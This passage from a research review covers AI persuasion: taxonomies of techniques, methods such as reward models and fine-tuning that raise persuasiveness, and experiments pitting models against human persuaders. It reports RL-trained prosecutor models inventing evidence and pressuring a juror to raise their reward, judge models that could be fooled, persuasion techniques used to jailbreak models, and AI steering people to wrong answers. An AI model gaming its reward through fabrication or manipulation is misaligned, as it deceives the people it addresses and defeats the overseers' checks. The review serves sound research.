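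To see how much the choice of list matters, suppose the vaccination chatbot writes: "Every other parent in your street has booked. Don't let your child be the one who ends up in hospital."

| List | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Cialdini's principles | Social proof | No obvious match |
| Aristotle's appeals (reasoning, credibility, emotion) | No obvious match | Emotion |
| El-Sayed and colleagues' manipulative strategies | Social conformity pressure | Stimulation of negative emotions |

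A study using the first list might report that the chatbot relies on social proof, while a study using the second might report that it relies on emotion. Only a study using the third would treat the message as suspect. These findings would be compatible, but nobody could combine them into a single estimate of how often chatbots use a given technique.

The lists differ partly because researchers made them for different material. Researchers need a category for scapegoating when they study propaganda, for example, but not when they study charity appeals. Chen and Yang complained that earlier lists covered only a few strategies or suited only one platform.

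Researchers also develop their categories in different ways. Chen and Yang began with psychological theory, including the Elaboration Likelihood Model, and then merged existing lists. *Persuasion Index* (2026) arranges 15 dimensions under Aristotle's three appeals and uses word lists and simple rules to measure them through 55 smaller features. The list in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) began as 50 candidates from open coding, in which researchers create labels as they read the material. Researchers were still making new lists five years after Chen and Yang offered a general one, and Bozdag and colleagues conclude that the field has no unified framework for persuasive strategies.

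Reusing a list of techniques at least makes studies comparable. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), which looks at the techniques models use in everyday conversations, applied Zeng and colleagues' list to 6,000 simulated exchanges. It also sorted users' replies into 15 styles. Dutt and colleagues (2021) classified the ways people resist persuasion and found that these often predicted the outcome of a conversation better than the persuader's tactics did.

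Some lists separate acceptable techniques from unacceptable ones. Zeng and colleagues label theirs "ethical" or "unethical", and *SafePersuasion* (2025) divides techniques into rational persuasion and manipulation before naming them individually. The division works well for outright lies. For example, Zeng and colleagues' sample messages against smoking include the claim that a single puff can instantly cause irreversible brain damage, which anyone who knows the facts can classify.

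Another of their samples asks the smoker to imagine their family watching them fall ill. It is meant to frighten, but smokers' families do go through this, and a smoker has reason to consider it. Whether the message is manipulative depends on how likely the illness is, how the message presents the risk and perhaps who receives it. None of this can be learned from the label "negative emotion appeal". Pauli and colleagues, whose scheme Bozdag and colleagues also describe, handle such cases better by defining unwanted persuasion as the misuse of ordinary appeals. An emotional appeal is then acceptable unless the persuader misuses it, though someone still has to decide what counts as misuse.

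A list of persuasion techniques can also serve as instructions for writing persuasive messages. Zeng and colleagues used theirs to write messages that got language models to break their safety rules. The messages worked very well, but Bozdag and colleagues consider it an open question whether the techniques affect models the same way they affect people.

### Other ways to divide the field

El-Sayed and colleagues classify AI persuasion by how it works on a person. They name six mechanisms:

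- trust and rapport
- anthropomorphism, or seeming human
- personalisation
- deception and lack of transparency
- manipulative strategies, such as threats and scapegoating
- changes to how the system presents a choice

El-Sayed and colleagues link each mechanism to model features that contribute to it, such as flattery, which helps build rapport. They also rank the mechanisms by risk of harm, with deception and manipulative strategies at the top and personalisation at the bottom, and separately list eight kinds of harm. This classification would help the vaccination chatbot's developers more than the grid of roles does, because it identifies features they could change, such as a tendency to praise every question.

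El-Sayed and colleagues call their list a starting point and admit that some features overlap. For example, a chatbot that adapts to a user's views may be hard to distinguish from one that adapts to their mood. They also call their ranking inexact. Personalisation's low rank looks especially doubtful, since they point out that it can make deception more effective. Because they consider only influence on people, their scheme does not cover a user who persuades a chatbot to break its rules.

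Reviewers can also sort studies by application, by the factor that might make a message more persuasive, and by research method. An experiment by Salvi and colleagues (2024), in which people debated either GPT-4 or another person, would be classed under debate, personalisation and experiments with human participants. This scheme helps readers who want to know whether personalisation works, because it groups all the studies that tested it and shows which used human participants. But it separates studies of the same technique if one concerns health and the other politics. It also classes research on persuading AI systems as one more application, although that research addresses a different question.

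*Social Influence Dialogue Systems* (Chawla, Shi and colleagues, 2023) classifies conversations by the participants' situation, drawing on 22 datasets from areas such as games, therapy, online selling and argument. In a symmetric task, both sides have their own goals, as when two neighbours at a campsite bargain over supplies. In an asymmetric task, such as counselling, one side tries to influence the other. The paper also separates tasks where the background stays the same, such as asking for donations to one charity, from those where it changes each time, such as debates on different topics.

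The distinction between symmetric and asymmetric tasks is useful because a negotiation has no single persuader. Each campsite neighbour is trying to persuade the other, and one's success may mean a worse deal for the other. Chawla and colleagues also recommend judging a system on its command of language, the outcome, and how the other person feels afterwards. A buyer who gets a low price but makes the seller hate them has arguably failed. However, the survey covers only conversations, so it excludes persuasive leaflets and advertisements. It also predates ChatGPT, and many of the methods it classifies are for planning replies, which today's language models can often do without them.

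Calvaresi and colleagues asked sixteen questions about each of the 92 health studies they reviewed, including what legal problems could arise and what part explanations play. The other schemes barely touch on some of the issues these questions raise. For example, a user who tells a health app about diseases in the family also reveals information about relatives, who never agreed to this and may not know about it. Explanations raise a different problem, because the reason a system gives for its advice can also persuade the user. One nutrition coach in the review justifies a recipe by telling the user it is high in protein. If such a reason is misleading, the trust it creates can do harm.

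A list of questions does not show which studies belong together, though, so it is not quite a classification. The results also apply mainly to an earlier generation of software, since the most common technologies were mobile devices, websites and sensors. About 60% of the studies described only a concept. Calvaresi and colleagues also define persuasion as something that leaves a person's choices intact and may add to them, so they treat manipulation as a risk of persuasion rather than a form of it. Their review and Bozdag and colleagues' therefore use "persuasion" to mean different things.

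### Do the three roles hold up?

The roles do not sort papers by how dangerous the research is. A paper on training a model to promote vaccination and one on training a model to sell a fake cure would both come under "generating, persuader", so a regulator looking for the riskiest research would have to read both. El-Sayed and colleagues' scheme would at least separate honest arguments from deception.

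Some research also fits in two categories. In the earlier version's diagram, five papers appear under both evaluating and generating persuasion. One is Salvi and colleagues' debate experiment, which measured changes of opinion and also tested whether a model became more persuasive when given personal information about its opponent. Bozdag and colleagues put attacks on models under generating persuasion because someone has to write the attack, though they call this situation "AI as Persuadee". They put detection under evaluating, although a detector that flags fraud is also a safeguard.

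The categories also overlap because a persuader is defined by its role in a conversation, while a judge is defined by its task, which is much the same as evaluating persuasion. This makes it easy to find research for the "evaluating, judge" cell of the grid and hard to find it for "generating, judge". The persuader category does not distinguish models that persuade people from models that persuade other models, although Bozdag and colleagues warn that results from tests between models may not hold for people.

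The survey's coverage is also limited. It deals mainly with English text and has a short separate section on images, video and other languages. Bozdag and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how culture affects which strategies people use and which ones work. We may therefore learn little about, for example, persuasion by voice in Hindi, even from parts of the grid that contain many studies.

The scheme still has strengths. Bozdag and colleagues present the roles as perspectives on each task rather than as separate categories, so a paper can have two labels without contradicting the scheme. The emphasis on AI as a persuadee also improves on schemes in which only people can be influenced, and it matters more as companies let AI agents deal with strangers and with each other. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), which studies persuasion between AI agents, calls the division into persuader, persuadee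 and judge "a key conceptual framework".

Thinking in terms of roles also suggests experiments and shows how they could go wrong. Bozdag and colleagues propose training three models together: a persuader that learns to be more convincing, a persuadee that learns to resist manipulation, and a judge that learns to assess both. The judge can be persuaded too, so if the persuader found a way to fool it, training would reward the trick. Moore and colleagues' ordinary simulated persuadees posed the same danger.

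## What makes a language model more persuasive?

Developers have four main ways to make a language model more persuasive. Suppose a charity wants a chatbot that asks people for donations:

- prompting: the charity tells the model how to argue, for example by telling a story about one child
- adding information: the charity gives the model facts to use, or a profile of the person it is talking to
- fine-tuning: the charity trains the model further on conversations that ended in a donation, so that it imitates them
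- optimising for success: the charity scores possible replies by how persuasive they are likely to be, and uses the scores to choose between drafts or to train the chatbot

The scores for a chatbot's replies often come from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which replies will persuade. They can be used to choose between drafts, which leaves the chatbot unchanged, or to train the chatbot through reinforcement learning. In that training, the chatbot produces many replies, and each round makes the high-scoring kinds more likely.

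Anyone who uses a chatbot can change its prompt. Fine-tuning and optimisation usually also need records of which conversations succeeded.

### Strategies from human conversations

*Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019) introduced PersuasionForGood, a dataset of 1,017 conversations between pairs of crowdworkers. One person in each pair, chosen at random, was asked to persuade the other to give part of their pay to Save the Children. At the end, both privately entered how much real money they would donate, and 54% of the persuadees gave something.

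The researchers labelled the sentences in 300 of these conversations with ten persuasion strategies. Seven were appeals, such as citing the charity's record, asking for a small sum before a larger one ("foot in the door"), or promising to donate too ("self-modelling"). The other three were types of question, such as "Do you have kids?" The labels show what people do when they ask for money, but they are weaker evidence of what works, because persuaders chose their own strategies and may have chosen differently when the other person already seemed willing.

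Later chatbots followed these strategies in a planned order, with a language model supplying the wording. Some strategies don't transfer well from people to machines. A person who offers to match a donation may mean it, but a chatbot has no money to give. One person who tested such a chatbot complained that it claimed to donate regularly, as if it were human.

### Checking the facts before replying

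The tester's complaint comes from *Zero-shot Persuasive Chatbots with LLM-Generated Strategies and Information Retrieval* (Furumai, Legaspi and colleagues, 2024). The paper's own system, PersuaBot, lets the language model choose its strategies and then checks its claims. In one example, the model drafted an appeal about Maria, a girl it had invented, who had left school to help her family and went back thanks to Save the Children.

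PersuaBot splits a draft into parts and labels each with its purpose, such as "tell an impact story" for the part in this example. It then looks for evidence for each claim in pages from the charity's website. If it finds none, it searches for a true fact that would serve the same purpose. Searching for Maria would have been useless, but searching for a child the charity had helped turned up Maha and Maya, two sisters injured by a landmine in Yemen. If the second search fails, PersuaBot drops that part of the reply. Finally, the model rewrites the whole message around the remaining facts.

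Furumai and colleagues had 160 crowdworkers each talk to one of four chatbots and rate how persuasive it was, from 1 to 5. PersuaBot, a fact-checking chatbot built on GPT-3.5, averaged 3.9, and ordinary GPT-3.5 averaged 3.5. With only 40 people per chatbot, that difference could be due to chance. In conversations with simulated users, PersuaBot and the unmodified models received similar ratings. Evidence supported 94.3% of PersuaBot's claims and 76.1% of GPT-3.5's. Checking facts therefore seems to have made the chatbot much more accurate without making it noticeably less persuasive.

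These results warrant caution because the participants were playing a role and rated the chatbot instead of giving money. Also, a claim counted as "supported" if it agreed with the charity's own website, which is unlikely to include the charity's failures, so PersuaBot can remove invented claims and still give a one-sided account.

### Learning which strategy to use

A strategy that works on one person may annoy another, so a system could also learn when to use each one. *DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026) tried this with an emergency operator who must persuade residents to leave before a wildfire arrives. One resident, Bob, wants to get on with his work. Another, Ross, is stranded in a van with elderly passengers.

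DiPS, short for Dialogue Policy Selection, starts with a set of operator styles drawn from recorded conversations. It learns to estimate Q(h, z), how well the conversation will turn out if the operator uses style z after conversation history h. A recorded conversation gets a reward of 1 if the resident agreed to leave and 0 if not, and the learning method passes credit for a success back to earlier turns. At each turn of a new conversation, DiPS picks the style with the highest value and adds instructions and examples for that style to the prompt of GPT-4o-mini, the language model that writes the reply.

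Zhang and colleagues compared DiPS with the same model given a plain prompt and with a version that looked up relevant past replies without sorting them by style. The table shows how often residents agreed to leave.

| Residents | DiPS | Plain prompt | Past replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, first version | 63% | 81% | 78% |
| Played by people | 79% | 74% | 68% |
| Simulated, revised version | 92% | 88% | 78% |

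DiPS came last in the first simulation and first with people, so a developer who had tested it only on simulated residents would probably have abandoned it. But its lead with people was tiny. The percentages average across characters, some of whom appeared much more often than others. In a simple count of conversations, DiPS succeeded in 44 out of 54 and the plain prompt in 42.

After seeing the results with people, the researchers gave the simulated residents more specific demands and improved DiPS's prompts, so the revised simulation is not independent confirmation either. In that simulation, a fixed style unsuited to the resident succeeded only 51% of the time, which suggests that avoiding a bad strategy may matter more than finding the best one.

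People playing Ross agreed in only half of their conversations, often because the model sounded plausible but never made a firm plan to fetch the passengers, a problem that better wording would not have solved.

When the reward comes only at the end of a conversation, it is also hard to tell which turn made the difference. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, instead give a reward after every turn, based on the probabilities that a simulated persuadee assigns to different answers when asked about its state of mind. This feedback is much more detailed, but its quality is limited by the quality of the simulation.

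### The largest comparison

The best evidence on which methods make a language model more persuasive comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). Adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. They rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers randomly varied the model, its prompt, its training and whether it had information about the person, and compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

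The paper's three experiments had 42,357 different participants, according to the methods section of the accepted version. Many took part in more than one experiment, with an average of about 1.8 entries per person. The abstract gives the total number of entries, 76,977, as the sample, and the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* describes this as nearly 77,000 participants. Repeat participation does not bias the comparisons, because everyone was assigned at random each time.

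The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the persuasive effect. The last column gives the typical effect without the change.

| Change | Added effect | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to give facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Reward model, with open Llama models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Reward model, with commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Fine-tuning Llama models on persuasive conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) | 7.3 |
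| Ten times more computation in the initial training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 | 8.5 |

To build the reward model, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a person's opinion would change. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The method probably helped commercial models less because their drafts were more alike, so choosing among them made less difference.

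In the summary of their 2025 preprint, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report that post-training increased persuasiveness by up to 51%. This figure seems to refer to a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They found that the reward model raised its effect from about six points to about nine, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. A group with modest resources could therefore build a strong persuader without relying on a company that might refuse to help.

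Ordinary updates can also change how persuasive a model is. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version in a direct comparison, although the two are thought to be the same size. OpenAI had changed the post-training, but outsiders don't know how, or whether the company noticed the effect on persuasion.

The 27% gain from prompting compares a prompt that asked for facts and evidence, at 10.6 points, with a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible, at 8.3. The researchers tested eight prompts, several based on research into how people persuade each other. Two of these did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which links a position to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the listener's views. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these techniques may still work well when people use them,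 for instance if listeners find a machine's sympathy less convincing than a person's.

### Why might more claims persuade?

Hackenburg and colleagues think that the successful methods work largely by adding more information to the conversation. They used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims, found 466,769, and confirmed on a sample that its counts closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. Prompts that produced more claims also tended to persuade more, with each extra claim corresponding to about 0.3 points. When told to give information, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other prompts. The reward model also increased the number of claims, especially in the models whose persuasiveness it improved most. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across experimental conditions.

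This is good evidence that the number of claims correlates with persuasion, but it does not prove that more claims cause more persuasion. The researchers randomly assigned prompts, not numbers of claims, and a prompt that asks for evidence may also change a reply's tone, structure and length. With only eight prompts, the estimated correlation of 0.77 was also imprecise, with an uncertainty interval from 0.09 to 0.99.

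If the claims do persuade, this may be because people treat a long list of facts from a fluent chatbot as a sign that the case is strong. Students with nothing at stake in Petty and Cacioppo's tuition-fee experiment did something similar when they in effect counted the arguments. Or people may think about the facts and learn from them, which would be much closer to rational persuasion. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, conditions in which people said they had learned more were also more persuasive, but people can feel they have learned something from a false claim.

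An experiment could separate these explanations by fixing the length and tone of the replies while varying the number and quality of the claims. If weak claims worked as well as strong ones, people would be using the number of claims as a cue. Following up some weeks later would also help, because attitudes based on careful thought tend to last longer. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month, but this does not show which kinds of claim produced the lasting effect.

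### More persuasive and less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues had another model search the web and rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% did. Several of the methods that increased persuasion lowered this share:

- The prompt for facts and evidence lowered it from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 GPT-4o, compared with the other prompts.
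- The reward model lowered it by 2.2 percentage points for the Llama models.
- The March 2025 GPT-4o had a share 12.5 points lower than the August 2024 version.

The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most effective model, prompt, training and personal information. The average effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conditions. Conversations with this combination contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, while the typical conversation contained 5.6, 16% of them inaccurate. A person would therefore hear nearly seven inaccurate claims instead of about one. At 0.3 points per claim, the additional claims would account for roughly five of the 6.5 extra points.

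Inaccurate claims do not appear to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across the experiments, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. The errors seem to be a by-product of producing so many claims. A model asked for 25 facts on a narrow question may run out of facts it can reliably reproduce and start guessing, though the study did not test this explanation.

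The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy can be avoided. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points without reducing persuasion. Among the open models the researchers had trained in the same way for conversation, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. PersuaBot's results also suggest that a system can replace false claims with true ones and still persuade. But someone who optimises only for persuasion has no reason to correct false claims, since listeners rarely check them. Furumai and colleagues noticed that people who rated their chatbots assumed the claims were true.

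### Does it help to know the person?

Studies seem to disagree about whether personalisation makes a language model more persuasive, although many warnings about persuasive AI assume that a model will be most dangerous when it knows whom it is talking to. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported a clear benefit in a series of studies with 1,788 people. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no benefit for political messages. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) had 900 people debate GPT-4 or another person, and reported that personal information made GPT-4 more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues' large study later found a small benefit.

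| Study | What the model had | Result, compared with no personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | A psychological profile | More influential messages |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Ten facts such as age, race and party | No detectable gain |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six facts such as age, education and politics | Odds of greater agreement 49% higher, but could be chance |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | The person's opinion and reasons, sometimes with nine further facts | 0.43 points more |

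The table gives the corrected result for Salvi and colleagues. They originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal information than without it. Their *Author Correction*, published in September 2026, replaced this finding because of a calculation error. The margin of error now runs from 3% lower odds to 128% higher odds, so the benefit of personal information could be zero, small or large.

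The experiment's best-known result, an 81% increase in the odds, still stands, but it compares GPT-4 with personal information to human debaters without it. The figure therefore combines the effect of the information with the difference between GPT-4 and a person. Other researchers have nevertheless used it as an estimate of the effect of personalisation.

Researchers also use "personalisation" to mean different things. Matz and colleagues matched messages to psychological traits, so an outgoing person might read about a lively crowd. In a letter, Teeny and Matz argued that the simple demographic facts used in Hackenburg and Margetts's study were too crude, and that GPT-4's messages had hardly differed from one person to the next. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) accepted that the messages had differed only slightly, but pointed out that facts such as party and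 age strongly shape political opinions and are what campaigns can obtain. Both sides agreed that better methods of personalisation might work.

They also disagreed about measurement. Hackenburg and Margetts stressed that their experiment measured changes in attitude directly, unlike several of the studies Teeny and Matz had cited. One of those studies, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky's *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), found that people rated political advertisements as more persuasive when the wording suited their personality. But people can find a message well made or relevant to them without changing their minds.

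A chatbot can also learn about someone during a conversation, which it can't do when it sends a single message. If a person says they oppose a new railway because of the noise, the model can talk about noise without having a profile of them. This may be why a profile added so little in Hackenburg and colleagues' study.

For political conversations, the estimate of 0.43 points deserves the most weight, because it comes from by far the largest sample and compares models that differ only in the information they have about the person. It is also close to the 0.4 points that Hadoux and colleagues' tuition-fee chatbot gained from tailoring its arguments. Personalisation can work only to the extent that people respond differently to the same argument, and on political issues they seem to respond fairly similarly. The finding may not apply to advertising, where taste matters more, or to a system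 that has interacted with someone for years.

### What does each stage of training add?

Hackenburg and colleagues found that fine-tuning on successful conversations hardly helped, but Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues found a clear benefit in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (October 2026). They started with a small Llama model from which another developer had removed most of the tendency to refuse requests. It still did not follow an instruction to make texts more persuasive, so they trained it on conspiracy websites until it did. Next, they fine-tuned it on persuasive arguments. They then used preference optimisation, which trained it to favour whichever of two arguments for the same claim had changed people's minds more.

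The researchers randomly divided 835 Americans into five groups, who read texts on ten political issues. One group read neutral texts. The others read texts adapted to their profiles, written by GPT-4 or by the Llama model after one of its three training stages.

| Text | Average change in attitude |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |
| Llama after conspiracy training | 0.103 |
| Llama after fine-tuning on arguments | 0.178 |
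| Llama after preference optimisation | 0.185 |

Fine-tuning increased the change by 0.3 standard deviations, while preference optimisation had no detectable further effect. Both stages used the same collection of arguments, so Dalmiere and colleagues suggest that the model may already have learned most of what it could from them during fine-tuning.

This does not necessarily contradict Hackenburg and colleagues, who fine-tuned models that could already hold a normal conversation. Dalmiere and colleagues started with a model trained on conspiracy websites, and some of the improvement may have come from repairing its writing. A group that read texts by the original Llama model would have helped to settle this. Their study also used single texts instead of conversations.

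The GPT-4 result is surprising, since other experiments have found that model persuasive. Every model had the reader's profile, so the study cannot show whether personalisation helped, only that a profile doesn't guarantee success. The paper's additional analysis puts GPT-4 clearly ahead of the neutral text at low, middle and high initial levels of agreement, which is hard to reconcile with the averages in the table. The researchers did not register their plan in advance, so the findings need repeating before anyone relies on them.

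### Can a reward count more than success?

If a developer rewards a model only for changing minds, any technique that works will earn the reward. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) studied this using records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. A small language model, acting as prosecutor, received a fixed list of evidence and had three turns to persuade a juror, played by another model. The prosecutor's reward was essentially the rise in the juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted.

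Reinforcement learning made language models playing a prosecutor better at persuading a stubborn juror. After 100 rounds of training, the average increase in the juror's belief grew from 0.49 to 0.86 for one model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for another. But the models also invented more claims, going from about one per trial to more than six. In a murder case involving rumours of a ghost, the prosecutor asserted that nobody had reported seeing the ghost on the night of the killing, a claim that was not in the evidence. The models also put more pressure on the juror, with lines such as "I urge you to update your belief".

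Honest techniques such as logical argument also went with larger changes in belief, but the reward gave the model no reason to prefer them. Wei and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for each type of forbidden technique that the prosecutor used:

reward = rise in belief − 0.3 × number of forbidden techniques

Suppose one prosecutor raises the juror's belief from 0.1 to 0.9 using two forbidden techniques, and another raises it from 0.1 to 0.5 honestly. Under the original reward, the first scores 0.8 and the second scores 0.4. With the penalty, the first loses 0.6 and scores 0.2, while the second still scores 0.4.

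Training with the penalty reduced the use of forbidden techniques by 55% to 57%. Persuasion still rose by 26% to 27%, much less than without the penalty. When the researchers first fine-tuned the models on honest examples written by a stronger model, forbidden techniques fell by 61% to 72% and persuasion rose by 31% to 49%. False and misleading claims were harder to remove than pressure.

Other remedies worked less well. Listing the forbidden techniques in the prompt helped at first, but the effect faded during training, even though the models' written reasoning showed that they had identified which techniques were forbidden. A model trained to recognise invented claims did so almost perfectly, but it still used about as many forbidden techniques as before.

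A reward can take honesty into account, but the model then becomes somewhat less persuasive. It is unclear how large this loss would be with people. In the courtroom simulation, the same language model played the juror and identified the forbidden techniques, so a prosecutor that learned to fool it could both persuade the juror and hide its use of those techniques. The simulated juror's beliefs changed more when the prosecutor invented claims, but Hackenburg and colleagues found no such benefit with people. A reward based on human reactions might therefore do less to encourage lying. Outside a courtroom exercise, there is also no complete list of evidence to check each claim against.

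Accounting for the persuadee's interests is harder. *PersuaRL* (2026), a system for selling insurance, combines rewards for five aspects of a conversation, including whether the chatbot avoids repeating itself and how persuasive and engaging another model rates it. All five concern the quality of the persuasion, so a conversation can score well even if the customer doesn't need the policy.

In the wildfire exercise, a resident who agrees to leave is almost certainly better off, so rewarding agreement also serves the resident. With insurance, a customer can agree to buy a policy and be no better off. A developer could ask customers a year later whether they were glad they had bought the policy, but that feedback would be slow for a method that needs scores for thousands of replies. Otherwise, someone would have to judge in advance what each customer needs, and a company that profits from the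 sale may not be the right one to do it.

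## How far do AI systems change people's minds, in experiments and in everyday use?

In experiments, the best language models now change people's minds more effectively than skilled human persuaders do. The measured effects are far smaller in ordinary use, where people seldom have the kind of long conversation on a chosen subject that an experiment guarantees.

### The first comparisons

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared AI persuaders directly with human ones, with 17,422 participants and 12 separate comparisons. It found no clear difference between the two. AI's average advantage was 0.02 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

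The individual results varied much more than chance would explain, which is unsurprising because the studies had little in common. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven comparisons used a single written message and five used a conversation. Some studies measured opinions about policies, while one measured only how effective a vaccination message seemed to people.

Hölbling and colleagues found that neither the model, the format nor the topic explained the differences between studies on its own. A formula combining all three accounted for 82% of the variation. In that formula, AI did about half a standard deviation better in conversations than in single messages. But the formula had six adjustable numbers and only 12 results to fit, so it might have fitted almost any results, as the researchers warn. It also ranked GPT-3 models above GPT-4 models, which is hard to believe.

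The search for studies ended in May 2025. When the researchers added the studies in date order, the average moved from a slight human advantage to a tie. Models may have been improving, or later studies may have more often let them hold a conversation.

### Champions, canvassers and crowdworkers

Most early studies compared AI with ordinary people who had little reason to try hard. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited much stronger human persuaders. Across four experiments, persuaders had 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

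In the first three experiments, each persuadee rated their agreement with one of ten positions on UK policy from 0 to 100. A website then matched them with a person or an AI for a text conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes, and they rated the position again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about something non-political. The AI persuaders were six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Their prompt told them to provide information, the strategy that had worked best in the 2025 study in *Science*.

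| Human persuaders | Who they were | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 crowdworkers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | The 87 best from a tournament of 1,154 crowdworkers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a UK fundraising firm, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | 6.9 | 5.9 |

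AI's own effect was about 13 points. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the ten positions themselves and did about eight hours of paid research. They earned an average bonus of £8.50 per conversation, and the best persuader in each of the three stronger groups won £1,000. But the humans could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, which put them at a disadvantage. Canvassers usually work in person, so the text chat also kept them from using many of their skills.

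A few people could be much more persuasive than the average, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each human persuader's effect separately. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, four points below the AI average in the first two experiments. Most persuaders had too few conversations for a precise estimate, and the method pulled individual results towards the group average. Without that adjustment, there was still no sign that anyone was more persuasive than the AI.

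### What happens when the AI has to slow down?

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and began to arrive in under a second. To test whether these differences in length and speed explained the gap, the second experiment strengthened the human side and handicapped the AI.

Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. Before coaching, the AI led the same group by 6.0 points in the first experiment. The table shows a smaller lead of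 4.6 points because it uses the AI's average across three experiments.

To handicap the AI, the researchers gave it a target of 51 words per message and made it wait about 92 seconds before each reply. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (margin of error from −1.7 to 1.6). Checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, which fits the idea that models persuade largely by supplying information.

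This experiment is better evidence for that idea than the correlations in the *Science* study, because the researchers assigned the handicap at random. But the handicap made the AI's messages both shorter and slower, so testing long, slow messages or short, instant ones would help show which change matters. Writing briefly may also limit more than the number of claims an AI can make. For instance, it may leave less room to answer everything the other person said.

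Message for message, these models argued about as well as coached champions. Outside an experiment, nothing delays their replies, so they would usually keep their advantage in a long text chat. They might lose it where messages must be short or where people speak aloud, which Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research.

### Asking for real money

The fourth experiment measured donations, because people can change their opinions without giving anything up. Each person being persuaded received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after the conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, prompted to explain concretely what a donation would achieve.

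Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence. More people gave something after talking to the AI, and those who gave donated larger amounts.

The result answers the objection that people merely say they agree with a chatbot. It is less clear how far it applies to larger sums. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, argues that the paper overstates this finding, because giving away part of a pound they have just received may be nothing like people's ordinary decisions to donate. Persuading people to set up a monthly direct debit would be a harder test and closer to what fundraising firms want.

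### Persuading people of something false

Opinions about policy can't be marked right or wrong, so the experiments above cannot show whether people ended up better or worse informed. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used a quiz instead. Participants earned money for correct answers to ten two-option questions. Some took the quiz alone. Others had a chat partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person, who tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

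| Chat partner | Correct answers when the partner argued for the right option | Correct answers when the partner argued for the wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 82% | 55% |
| A person | 78% | 62% |

People working alone answered 70% of the questions correctly. Claude therefore raised accuracy more than human persuaders did when it argued for right answers and lowered it more when it argued for wrong ones, with a larger gap for wrong answers. A second model, DeepSeek v3, clearly beat human persuaders only when it argued for wrong answers. That comparison is weaker because it reused the human results from the first experiment.

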